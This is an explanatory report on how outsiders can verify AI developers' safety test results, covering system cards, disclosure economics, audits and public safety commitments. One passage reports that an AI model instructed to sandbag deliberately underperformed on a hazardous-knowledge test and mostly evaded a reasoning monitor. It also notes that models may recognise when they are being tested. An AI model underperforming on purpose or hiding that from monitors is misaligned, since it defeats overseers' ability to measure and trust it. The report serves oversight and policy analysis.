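# How outsiders can verify AI developers' safety test results

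## What is being verified when a developer reports safety test results?

Before they release a new model, the companies that build the most capable AI systems test it for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also test how the model behaves when it works unsupervised and whether its safeguards hold. They usually publish a summary of the results with the model, in a document called a system card. Most of the underlying material stays inside the company, including the questions, the model's answers, the versions that staff tried, and the runs that went wrong. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators told the broadcaster NPR that transparency in the field is poor and that there are no common rules on what a report must include.

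Customers, insurers, investors and governments rely on developers' summaries of their safety test results, and the company that writes a summary earns money from releasing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. The paper uses "evaluation" for measuring what a model or a company does and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. A developer's claim, for instance that the risk of sabotage is very low, depends on a series of choices, and an outsider who wants to verify the claim has to know something about each of them.

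### From a test to a claim

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, and documented it in unusual detail. That makes the result of one test, on virology, easy to follow.

Developers save a series of versions of a model during development, called checkpoints, and can add safeguards to any of them or remove them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran its biology tests on one pre-release checkpoint, one "helpful-only" checkpoint that does not refuse requests, and two configurations with safeguards. Readers cannot see how many other checkpoints existed or what they scored.

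OpenAI then chose four tests to judge whether Astra could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. One of them is a set of 322 questions that virologists wrote for SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Outsiders do not know which other tests the company ran or considered, though OpenAI did disclose that it was retiring two older biology tests and reported their scores one last time.

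The developer also chooses the prompts, tools, computing time and number of attempts for each test. OpenAI warns that its results are a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompting or extra training might improve its performance. Outsiders cannot rerun a test on a checkpoint that the company never released.

Astra's virology result has three published values, partly because refusals were scored in different ways. OpenAI's raw score was 55.78%, which rose to 63.11% when it counted each refusal as correct to get a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. SecureBio excluded refused questions and reported 57.8%. Scoring does not fully explain the gap between the OpenAI and SecureBio results. If refusals earned nothing in OpenAI's raw score, excluding them would give about 60%, not 57.8%. The remaining difference could come from the checkpoint, the settings or chance,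 and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning threshold on the virology test whichever way refusals were counted. OpenAI set that threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The 36 virologists to whom SecureBio gave the questions averaged 22.1%. On another of the four tests, which had 60 questions about practical laboratory know-how, the result depended on how refusals were counted. The threshold was 80%, and Astra scored 63.33% raw and 90% with refusals counted as correct.

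The developer then interprets the scores. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests, counting refusals as correct, so OpenAI classed it as "High" in biology and chemistry. It stayed below the thresholds on four harder tests, meant to detect whether a model could help an expert create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI concluded that the "Critical" class did not apply. OpenAI says the thresholds for three of those harder tests were difficult to set, and that it chose them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, along with a statistical baseline for one of them. Outsiders can see the thresholds and the scores, but very little of the debate over where to set the thresholds.

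The safety claim was "High, not Critical", and OpenAI released the model with safeguards to match that rating. A worrying result does not have to stop a release, because a developer can argue either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards keep that ability from causing harm. Astra's release relied partly on the second argument, so an outsider would have to verify the safeguards as well as the scores.

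### Five ways a report can fail

The most blatant failure is reporting a number that no test produced. The errors found so far appear to be mistakes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (a developer's own written argument about how dangerous its models are) and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. OpenAI misconfigured its runs of a health test on Astra and corrected the scores 19 days after release. But nobody can tell an honest error from a fabrication without examining the underlying data.

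Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every published number is true. A developer might run a test on five checkpoints and publish only the most reassuring score, or drop a test that went badly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, includes the question of whether anyone ran the test on earlier versions without reporting it. Few system cards give readers enough information to answer this. However much a developer discloses, readers still have to presume that it has not left out the worst results. When Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026, the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised its candour and found it mildly reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

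A developer may also test one model and deploy another. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers had access to several checkpoints and reported on one that was "stated to be the representative launch candidate". They relied on OpenAI's word for this. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block hazardous requests. This is sensible for measuring the model's ability, which the filters would hide, but it provides little evidence of what customers will encounter. After an earlier test of GPT-5.5, also with the filters off, SecureBio (2026) stated that it could not draw a clear conclusion about how accurately the model would refuse requests once deployed.

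The difference between configurations can be large. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals reliably found a way, though an inconvenient one, to slip genetic sequences past a commercial screening program, while the launch candidate refused the task. In June 2026, Anthropic released a single model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a few trusted partners. In such a case, naming the underlying model does not identify which configuration was tested. Developers also do not always know what they are running. Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the automatic filters on its models, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed at the time (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

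A test can also be too weak to find the danger, sometimes because evaluators have too little time. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days with Astra before release, whereas a voluntary standard for evaluators describes 20 or more as often necessary. The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. These results show that Astra can sandbag when instructed to. They are not evidence that it did so in its real tests, but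 they weaken any claim that rests on a low score. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, argues more broadly that tests of whether models would misbehave are less reliable than developers present them to be, in part because models probably recognise when they are being tested.

Finally, honest and complete results may still not support the developer's conclusion. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and cited a survey on how people used the model. METR judged the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. The claim was therefore probably true, even though the published case for it was inadequate.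 *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) had made the same criticism of the industry in general the year before.

### Why developers do not publish everything

Full publication would expose much of this, but developers have good reasons to avoid it. Test records can reveal how a company trains its models and what it plans to sell. They can also help attackers, for example by describing in full how a model helped with a pathogen or exactly which requests got past a filter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, therefore allows a developer to withhold such details and provide an outside party's attestation instead.

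Test questions also lose their value once they are public, because they end up in later models' training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a private version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends.

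Each of these reasons is also a good excuse for withholding an embarrassing result. Readers of a system card can't tell from an omission whether the developer left out instructions for making a weapon or a poor score.

### Three arrangements, and a consequence

Attempts to solve this problem predate the current models. In April 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* how developers could move from ethical principles to "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. Their examples, a private translation service and an accident with a self-driving car, now look dated. They proposed institutional mechanisms such as outside auditing, software mechanisms such as audit trails, and hardware mechanisms such as secure chips. They also saw that a developer's legitimate worries about secrets could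 become a motive to evade scrutiny, so they proposed giving auditors privileged access. Most present schemes derive from one or more of these ideas.

A trusted intermediary, or verifier, is an outside person or body that sees private evidence and tells others which claims it supports. METR (2026) did this when Anthropic gave it the unredacted version of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. In a later exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) included a statement that, except where noted, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement gives readers an assurance from someone who has seen the missing text, but they must trust the intermediary's skill, access and independence, which vary. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four assurance levels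 and consider the top two not yet feasible, including the only level that could rule out serious deception by the company.

A public commitment is a developer's published promise about how it will test, report or act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines in advance what counts as a critical ability. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and before the launch it promised to give details of its testing in the system card. On September 29 executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a document at the White House that contains a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Such commitments give outsiders a standard by which to judge a developer's later conduct, but no access to private evidence.

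Cryptographic commitments and tamper-evident logs fix what the evidence was at a given moment. To make a commitment, the developer runs a results file and a secret random number through a standard formula and publishes the resulting short code, which does not reveal the file's contents. If the developer later gives an auditor the file and the number, the auditor repeats the calculation, and changing even one digit of the file produces a different code. A tamper-evident log extends this to a sequence of entries, so that nobody can alter or remove one unnoticed. Neither method shows that the original entry was true. For that, engineers look to hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which program it ran, and to zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs.

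The table sets out what each arrangement could catch in principle, if it worked as intended.

| Failure | Trusted intermediary | Public commitment | Cryptographic or logged record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented results | Yes, with the raw data or a rerun | No | Later changes only; invention itself needs attestation or a proof |
| Selective reporting | Yes, with access to every run | Partly, if the promise names the tests to be reported | Yes, if every run enters the log |
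| Different model deployed | Yes, with access before and after release | No | Yes, if the record identifies both models |
| Test too weak | Yes, with enough time and expertise | Partly, if critics can see the method in advance | No |
| Unsupported conclusion | Yes | Partly, if the threshold was set beforehand | No |

The intermediary's column looks best, but nearly every entry in it depends on access that the developer controls. The record requires less trust in people, but it covers only questions that can be settled by checking a file or a log. Experts must still judge whether a test was hard enough or an inference was sound, however good the record-keeping is.

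Liability, meaning legal responsibility for harm or for a false statement, has no column because it doesn't detect anything. It determines what a developer loses once somebody detects a failure. It can support any of the three, since a lie to an auditor, a broken promise or a code that does not match could each become evidence in court. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that audits build trust only if the auditors are themselves trusted and failing an audit has meaningful consequences.

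## When will a developer reveal bad results unprompted?

If developers published their bad results voluntarily, outsiders would not need auditors, promises or logs. Economists have long studied the same problem with sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. In 1981, two economists concluded that, under certain conditions, even a seller with a bad product will reveal everything. Later work has mostly examined what happens when those conditions do not hold, and several of them do not hold for AI safety tests.

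### Why silence can give a bad result away

Suppose three developers have each tested a model. If outsiders saw the results, they would value the models at 10, 5 and 0, where 10 is the safest. Each developer can publish its result or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Outsiders know the three values but not which developer has which.

Suppose three developers have models worth 10, 5 and 0. If all three stay silent about their test results, outsiders' best estimate for each model is the average, 5, so the developer with the 10 publishes. Outsiders now know that a silent developer has either a 5 or a 0, so they value its model at 2.5, and the developer with the 5 publishes too. Everyone then knows that the remaining model is worth 0, even if its developer stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

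*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that unravelling can happen without competition. Even a single seller will disclose everything if buyers are sceptical enough. Grossman's example is a box that might hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have said so. If the seller says "at least six", buyers assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Likewise, if a developer states only that its model scored below a danger threshold, readers should assume that it scored just below.

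In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. He also showed that if the buyer has time to take in only some of them, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. Readers of a system card are in a similar position to that buyer.

The argument holds only if disclosure is free and truthful and outsiders know that the results exist. Milgrom acknowledged that this last condition is a strong one. The buyers in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but readers of a system card cannot.

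Unprompted disclosure also depends on outsiders treating silence as a sign of bad results, and people often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. The informed players predicted this fairly accurately, so they had good reason to withhold bad news.

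Unravelling is far from complete among AI developers. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose, only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. The count does not show how many of the other nine tested their models without reporting the results and how many never ran the tests.

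### When outsiders cannot tell whether a result exists

Uncertainty about whether a firm has any news is enough to stop unravelling. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) asked why managers withhold news that would not reduce the firm's future earnings if released, such as an earnings forecast. One of his answers was that investors may not know whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the general model, in which firms publish every result above some threshold and hide every result below it.

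To work out the threshold t in a simple case, suppose that results are spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A developer has a result with probability p, and a developer without one cannot prove that it has none.

Silent developers come in two kinds. A share 1 − p of all developers have no result, and their models are worth ½ on average. A further share pt have a result below t, and theirs are worth t/2 on average. Outsiders cannot tell them apart, so they value every silent developer at the average of the whole group:

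[(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent. If silence earned more than t, developers with results slightly above t would hide them too. If it earned less, developers slightly below t would publish. Setting the average equal to t and multiplying out gives:

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution is:

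t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

If outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a developer has a result, the developer can hide any result in the worst 41%. If they think the chance is 90%, the developer can still hide any result in the worst 24%. The same formula gives the share of developers who stay silent and the share of those who are hiding a result.

| Chance that a developer holds a result | Results it hides | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
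|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Worst 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | Worst 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | Worst 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | Worst 9% | 10% | 90% |

Even when outsiders are 99% sure that a result exists, a developer gains by hiding the worst 9% of results. This leads outsiders to undervalue developers that really have no result. Those developers' models are worth 0.5 on average, but outsiders value them at 0.41 when they are 50% sure that a result exists and at 0.24 when they are 90% sure.

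The probability also differs from test to test, even within one company. If a company has reported a test for several models in a row, readers expect a score for the next one, and leaving it out would look bad. Outsiders have little idea whether the company ran that test on some intermediate checkpoint. As p falls towards zero, the threshold rises towards one half, so a developer could hide almost every below-average result of this kind. A system card can therefore contain all the scores readers expect and still omit bad ones they have no reason to expect.

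This may help explain why OpenAI published scores that put GPT-6 Astra above its own warning thresholds in biology. Readers expected those scores, and SecureBio had run one of the tests. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities may also impress customers as well as alarm regulators. Neither explanation would apply if a safeguard failed a test that nobody outside the company had heard of.

### What proof of testing would change

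Suppose a public register lists every test that a developer runs, without the results. The developer then can't pretend that it has no result, so p becomes 1.

Without the register, a developer with a result of 0.2 stays silent when outsiders are 90% sure that results exist, because they value a silent developer at 0.24. With the register, outsiders compare it only with other developers that are hiding results, whose average result is 0.12, so it does better by publishing. When it publishes, the average among those still hiding results falls, and unravelling starts again. Developers that ran no test also benefit, as long as the register is complete, because outsiders go back to valuing them at 0.5.

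Medicine has the most experience with voluntary disclosure of bad results. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) cites a comparison of published antidepressant trials with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies had published 36 of the 37 trials that the agency considered positive, but only three of the 36 that it considered negative or questionable. Anyone relying on the medical journals lacked the full list of trials that the agency had.

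Dahm and his co-authors modelled a company that can pay for a trial and then decide whether to publish the result, which may be positive, negative or inconclusive. They found that companies would ignore a voluntary register, and that a compulsory register alone would not end selective reporting. A compulsory register combined with a voluntary database of results would reveal every trial and every outcome, because a company with an inconclusive trial would use the database to prove that the result was not negative. However, companies would run fewer trials, because part of a trial's value to them is the option not to publish the result.

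Dahm and colleagues prefer, in principle, a voluntary results database with no register. This works if doctors and regulators can judge when a company would have found a trial worth running, because they can then treat a missing result as a failure. That encourages companies to run trials and publish the results. Where outsiders can't make that judgement, Dahm and colleagues give qualified support to adding a register. AI safety testing looks more like this second case, because outsiders seldom know which tests a developer would find worth running. Even if they did know, the laboratory evidence suggests that they would interpret missing results too generously.

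A register would also not prevent weak tests. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) studied sellers that choose which test to run and whether to publish the result. They concluded that simple pass/fail tests would probably dominate such a market, and that a planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard for a pass. A developer that picks its own tests and thresholds has the same freedom, so even if it registers and publishes everything, outsiders may learn only that its model passed an easy test.

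### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Instead of using a register, a government could require developers to publish whatever results they have. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found a paradox in such rules: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

Suppose, as in the first example, that a model is equally likely to be worth 10, 5 or 0. Its developer has not yet tested it, and testing costs next to nothing. If the developer has no duty to disclose results, outsiders who hear nothing suspect that it ran the test and got a 0. The developer would earn nothing by staying silent, so it tests the model and publishes the result.

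Now suppose the law requires developers to publish every result they hold, and they obey. Outsiders can then infer that a silent developer has no result, so they no longer penalize silence and value the model at the average, 5. If the developer ran the test, it would end up with 10, 5 or 0, which is also 5 on average, so even a small cost of testing is a reason not to test.

The example leaves out that developers also test to find faults before their customers do and to learn which safeguards to build. A law can also require the test itself, as Matthews and Postlewaite discuss. But AI changes too fast for any law to list every useful test, and the paradox would still apply to the tests it left optional.

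Drug regulation provides some evidence of how companies respond to a real duty to disclose. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, examines a 2017 FDA rule that widened and clarified the duty to report trial results. It looks mainly at Phase 2 trials, the middle stage of testing a new drug. Reporting of unsuccessful trials rose from 60% to 75%, and of successful ones from 85% to 92%. The rule had a larger effect on unsuccessful trials, which companies were least willing to report, but a quarter of them still went unreported.

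Research also slowed down. After the rule, the median Phase 2 trial took about 900 days to complete, up from about 700. The share of Phase 1 trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this mainly to companies waiting to learn from their rivals' results, which differs from the mechanism in the paradox. They acknowledge that other changes could explain the difference before and after the rule, but they also found that companies were less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results, and that this pattern appeared only from 2017 onwards.

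AI developers would probably have less reason to wait than drug companies, because a rival's safety test mostly concerns the rival's own model, while a rival's drug trial can show whether a whole type of drug works. The original paradox is a better reason for concern, particularly for tests whose results would require a developer to delay a release.

### When publishing is costly

Publishing a safety result usually has a downside, since it can help attackers or give away trade secrets. Smith's lecture notes include a second classic model, from the early 1980s, in which everyone knows the firm has a result but disclosing it has a fixed cost, c.

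Suppose results are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and developers with results below a threshold t stay silent. Silent developers are then worth t/2 on average. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing, which gives t − c, or by staying silent, so t − c = t/2 and t = 2c. A publishing cost of 0.1 keeps the worst 20% of results hidden. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

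Publishing costs and outsiders' doubt that a result exists together lead a developer to hide more results than either would alone. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that includes both. If outsiders are 90% sure that a result exists and publishing costs 0.1, the equation puts the threshold at 0.35, so the developer hides the worst 35% of results. It would hide the worst 24% with the doubt alone and the worst 20% with the cost alone.

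Bertomeu and colleagues treat the two obstacles as one. In their theory, each firm has its own cost of disclosure, which outsiders can't see. Dye's model is the special case in which the cost is zero for some firms and infinite for the rest. The theory fits AI developers well. Some gaps in a system card protect the public, while others hide a poor score. Because some developers have good reasons for silence, outsiders can't assume that a silent developer is hiding a bad result.

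The theory also explains why firms sometimes volunteer bad news. A firm's cost of disclosure can be negative, for instance if it faces a penalty for staying silent. When Bertomeu and his co-authors fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found many negative surprises, which the older models would rule out. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear a lawsuit if they withhold bad news. For AI developers, the law can also discourage disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that companies publish capability results to win customers, while reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits.

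Bertomeu and his co-authors show that full disclosure can still occur when publishing has a fixed cost, if very bad outcomes are common enough. Outsiders then find silence so alarming that even firms with poor results would rather pay to publish them. Tests for catastrophic abilities might meet this condition, but only if outsiders believe that a missing result could be that bad.

### A go-between who cannot check

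A developer that won't publish a result might still tell an intermediary in confidence. Later sections cover intermediaries who examine the evidence themselves. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, posted in November 2026, Dai and Merotto asked what an intermediary can achieve if it can't examine the evidence.

The go-between starts with no information and can't verify anything. It announces in advance how it will use the firms' reports. Each firm then learns a private fact about itself, sends the go-between a confidential report, which may be false, and receives a private recommendation, which it is free to ignore. The main example is a group of firms that compete on price. Every firm would like its rivals to charge more, so each is tempted to send whatever report would raise its rivals' prices. The go-between can reward honesty only with information about what the rivals will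 do.

Whether this is enough depends on what the firms know. Suppose each firm knows its own costs. A high-cost firm charges more, but it gains less when its rivals raise prices, because it earns less on each extra sale. If the firms acted on honest reports, a firm that reported high costs would face high prices from its rivals. Low-cost firms gain the most from those prices, so they would claim to have high costs. Dai and Merotto proved that the go-between is useless in such cases, however the costs are distributed.

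Now suppose that each firm knows how strong the demand for its product is. A firm with strong demand wants to charge more and also gains more when its rivals do. In this case the go-between can help if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average. It can ask each firm whether its demand is above or below a cutoff and, if all of them report low demand, sometimes tell them so. A firm that reports high demand faces higher prices from its rivals on average but gives up the chance to learn something valuable. With the right cutoff, each firm does best by telling the truth.

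These results hold for games in which the firms are alike except for their private facts, which are independent of one another. The firms' payoffs must also be linear-quadratic, and each firm must want to raise its price when the others raise theirs. A developer reporting safety results to the public is in a different situation, so the exact conditions do not carry over.

The developer's case is, if anything, harder, because every developer wants outsiders to think its model is safe, whatever its results were. A go-between who can't check the results would hear the same reassuring report from every developer and could offer nothing that only an honest one would accept. Even expert evaluators are in this position whenever they have to take a developer's word, as SecureBio did about which version of GPT-5.6 Sol was likely to launch.

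### Agreeing before the result or deciding after it

Dai and Merotto also consider a version in which firms decide whether to give the go-between direct access to their private facts before they learn those facts themselves. Firms then need no incentive to report honestly, because the go-between already has access. Their best total payoff is strictly higher than when they report after learning the facts, unless sharing no information was already the best policy.

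Suppose each firm privately learns the quality of its product, and higher quality raises both demand and costs. For some combinations of these effects, the firms would gain by agreeing in advance to share what they learn, but once they know their quality, no intermediary could get them to report it honestly. This is because a firm weighs all the positions it might end up in before it knows its quality, but afterwards cares only about the position it is in.

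Developers change their minds in the same way in Dye's model, where the results are verifiable. If the odds are even that a developer holds a result, hiding a result of 0.1 raises outsiders' valuation of its AI model from 0.1 to 0.41. But the suspicion this creates also lowers their valuation of models whose developers have no result, from 0.5 to 0.41. The expected gains and losses cancel exactly, because outsiders who reason correctly are right on average. A developer that has not yet run its tests therefore loses nothing on average by promising to publish whatever it finds. If it waits until it has a result of 0.1, publishing leaves its model valued 0.31 lower than hiding the result would.

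However, early commitment does not always favour openness. If publishing has a cost of 0.1 and everyone knows that results exist, 80% of developers publish, and the average developer loses 0.08 in costs with no change in its average valuation. Smith points out that such a firm would prefer to commit never to disclose. Customers, insurers and governments need the results for their own decisions, so they would have to ask for a promise of openness and make the promise worthwhile for the developer.

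They would also have to ask early enough, because a developer that tries out a test in private before promising to publish the official run already has a good idea of what the results will be. OpenAI had already seen worrying signs when it promised to publish details of Astra's cybersecurity testing. A promise is easy for a developer to make before any testing, but it is also the kind the developer will most want to get out of if the results are bad.

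## What does a public commitment guarantee?

Developers usually make public commitments before anyone knows what their tests will show, and some commitments are much easier to check than others. "We will test before release" is hard to check because outsiders can see the release but not the testing. To verify it, they would need dated test records and evidence linking the tested model to the released one. The records would also have to show how thorough the tests were, because an afternoon of easy questions would technically keep the promise. If the company promised to bring in outside testers, those testers can at least confirm that they took part.

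Anyone can check whether a developer has published a report it promised. When Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it published no model card (another name for a system card), although it had promised to share its test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a case of a developer not following through. Without a register of tests, it is much harder to establish that a published report is complete.

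A conditional rule has the form "if the model passes this threshold, we will take this action". To check whether a company kept such a rule, an outsider would need to see that the company fixed the threshold before it had the result, what the result was, and what the company then did. If the result stays private, outsiders can't distinguish a company that ignored its rule after its model passed the threshold from one whose model never reached it. Years may also pass before any model meets the condition, and until then the company has no record of keeping or breaking the rule.

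### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Most of the commitments concerned conduct. The first was to have insiders and outsiders "red-team" the models, or attack them to find their faults. The sixth was to publish information about the models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests.

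The first seven companies promised security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". The reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The July version also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could release a new model that the commitments did not cover. In September the White House changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

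Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They searched only documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

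The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish information. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but companies have sensible reasons not to describe their defences in detail.

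The points companies earned can also mislead. Fourteen of the 16 got full scores for marking AI-made audio and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either. When a company's conduct was mixed, Wang and colleagues gave it the point. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

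The results on safety testing were uneven. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every area of risk named in the commitment. The researchers also could not tell whether any company had changed its behaviour because of the commitments. The White House had not set up a way to monitor compliance.

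### Seoul and the safety frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a larger and more international group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Stelling and colleagues list twelve companies that published one and six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, scores AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The 2026 index, published more than two years after the summit, still urged Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) to publish a full framework.

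Conditional rules are the core of a framework. In a well-made framework, each threshold for a dangerous ability comes with a measurable standard for the safeguards, and the company stops if it cannot meet that standard. Stelling and her co-authors, who worked at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from each company would have scored 54%.

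The low total scores are unsurprising, since the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, but some of the individual gaps matter more for verification. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing whether they would pause development.

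Several companies also measured their own risk against their rivals'. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. To check a decision made under that rule, an outsider would need the competitors' private results as well as Google's.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold at an AI system "substantially accelerating" AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0, from September 2025, keeps the phrase but no longer includes the doubling figure.

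xAI's changes are more troubling because of their timing. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without them. The final version also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The thresholds were only in a draft, and xAI may have had good reasons to think them badly chosen. But fixing a threshold in advance is supposed to prevent exactly this sequence of events, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

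### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic gave a much longer explanation when it withdrew a more famous promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

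The pledge had an exception well before the company dropped it. Under the version in force from May 2025, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own model would then add little to overall risk. If it did, it had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. One executive explained that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to binding itself in advance. Anthropic (2026) said that it was keeping what had worked and adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and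 accountable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on risk reports, what the company may redact from them, and external review. In effect, Anthropic replaced a conditional rule with promises to publish and to let outsiders examine its reasoning. Outsiders can check these promises more easily than the old rule, and Anthropic has since published its August risk report. However, a duty to publish a risk report does not oblige the company to stop if the report is alarming.

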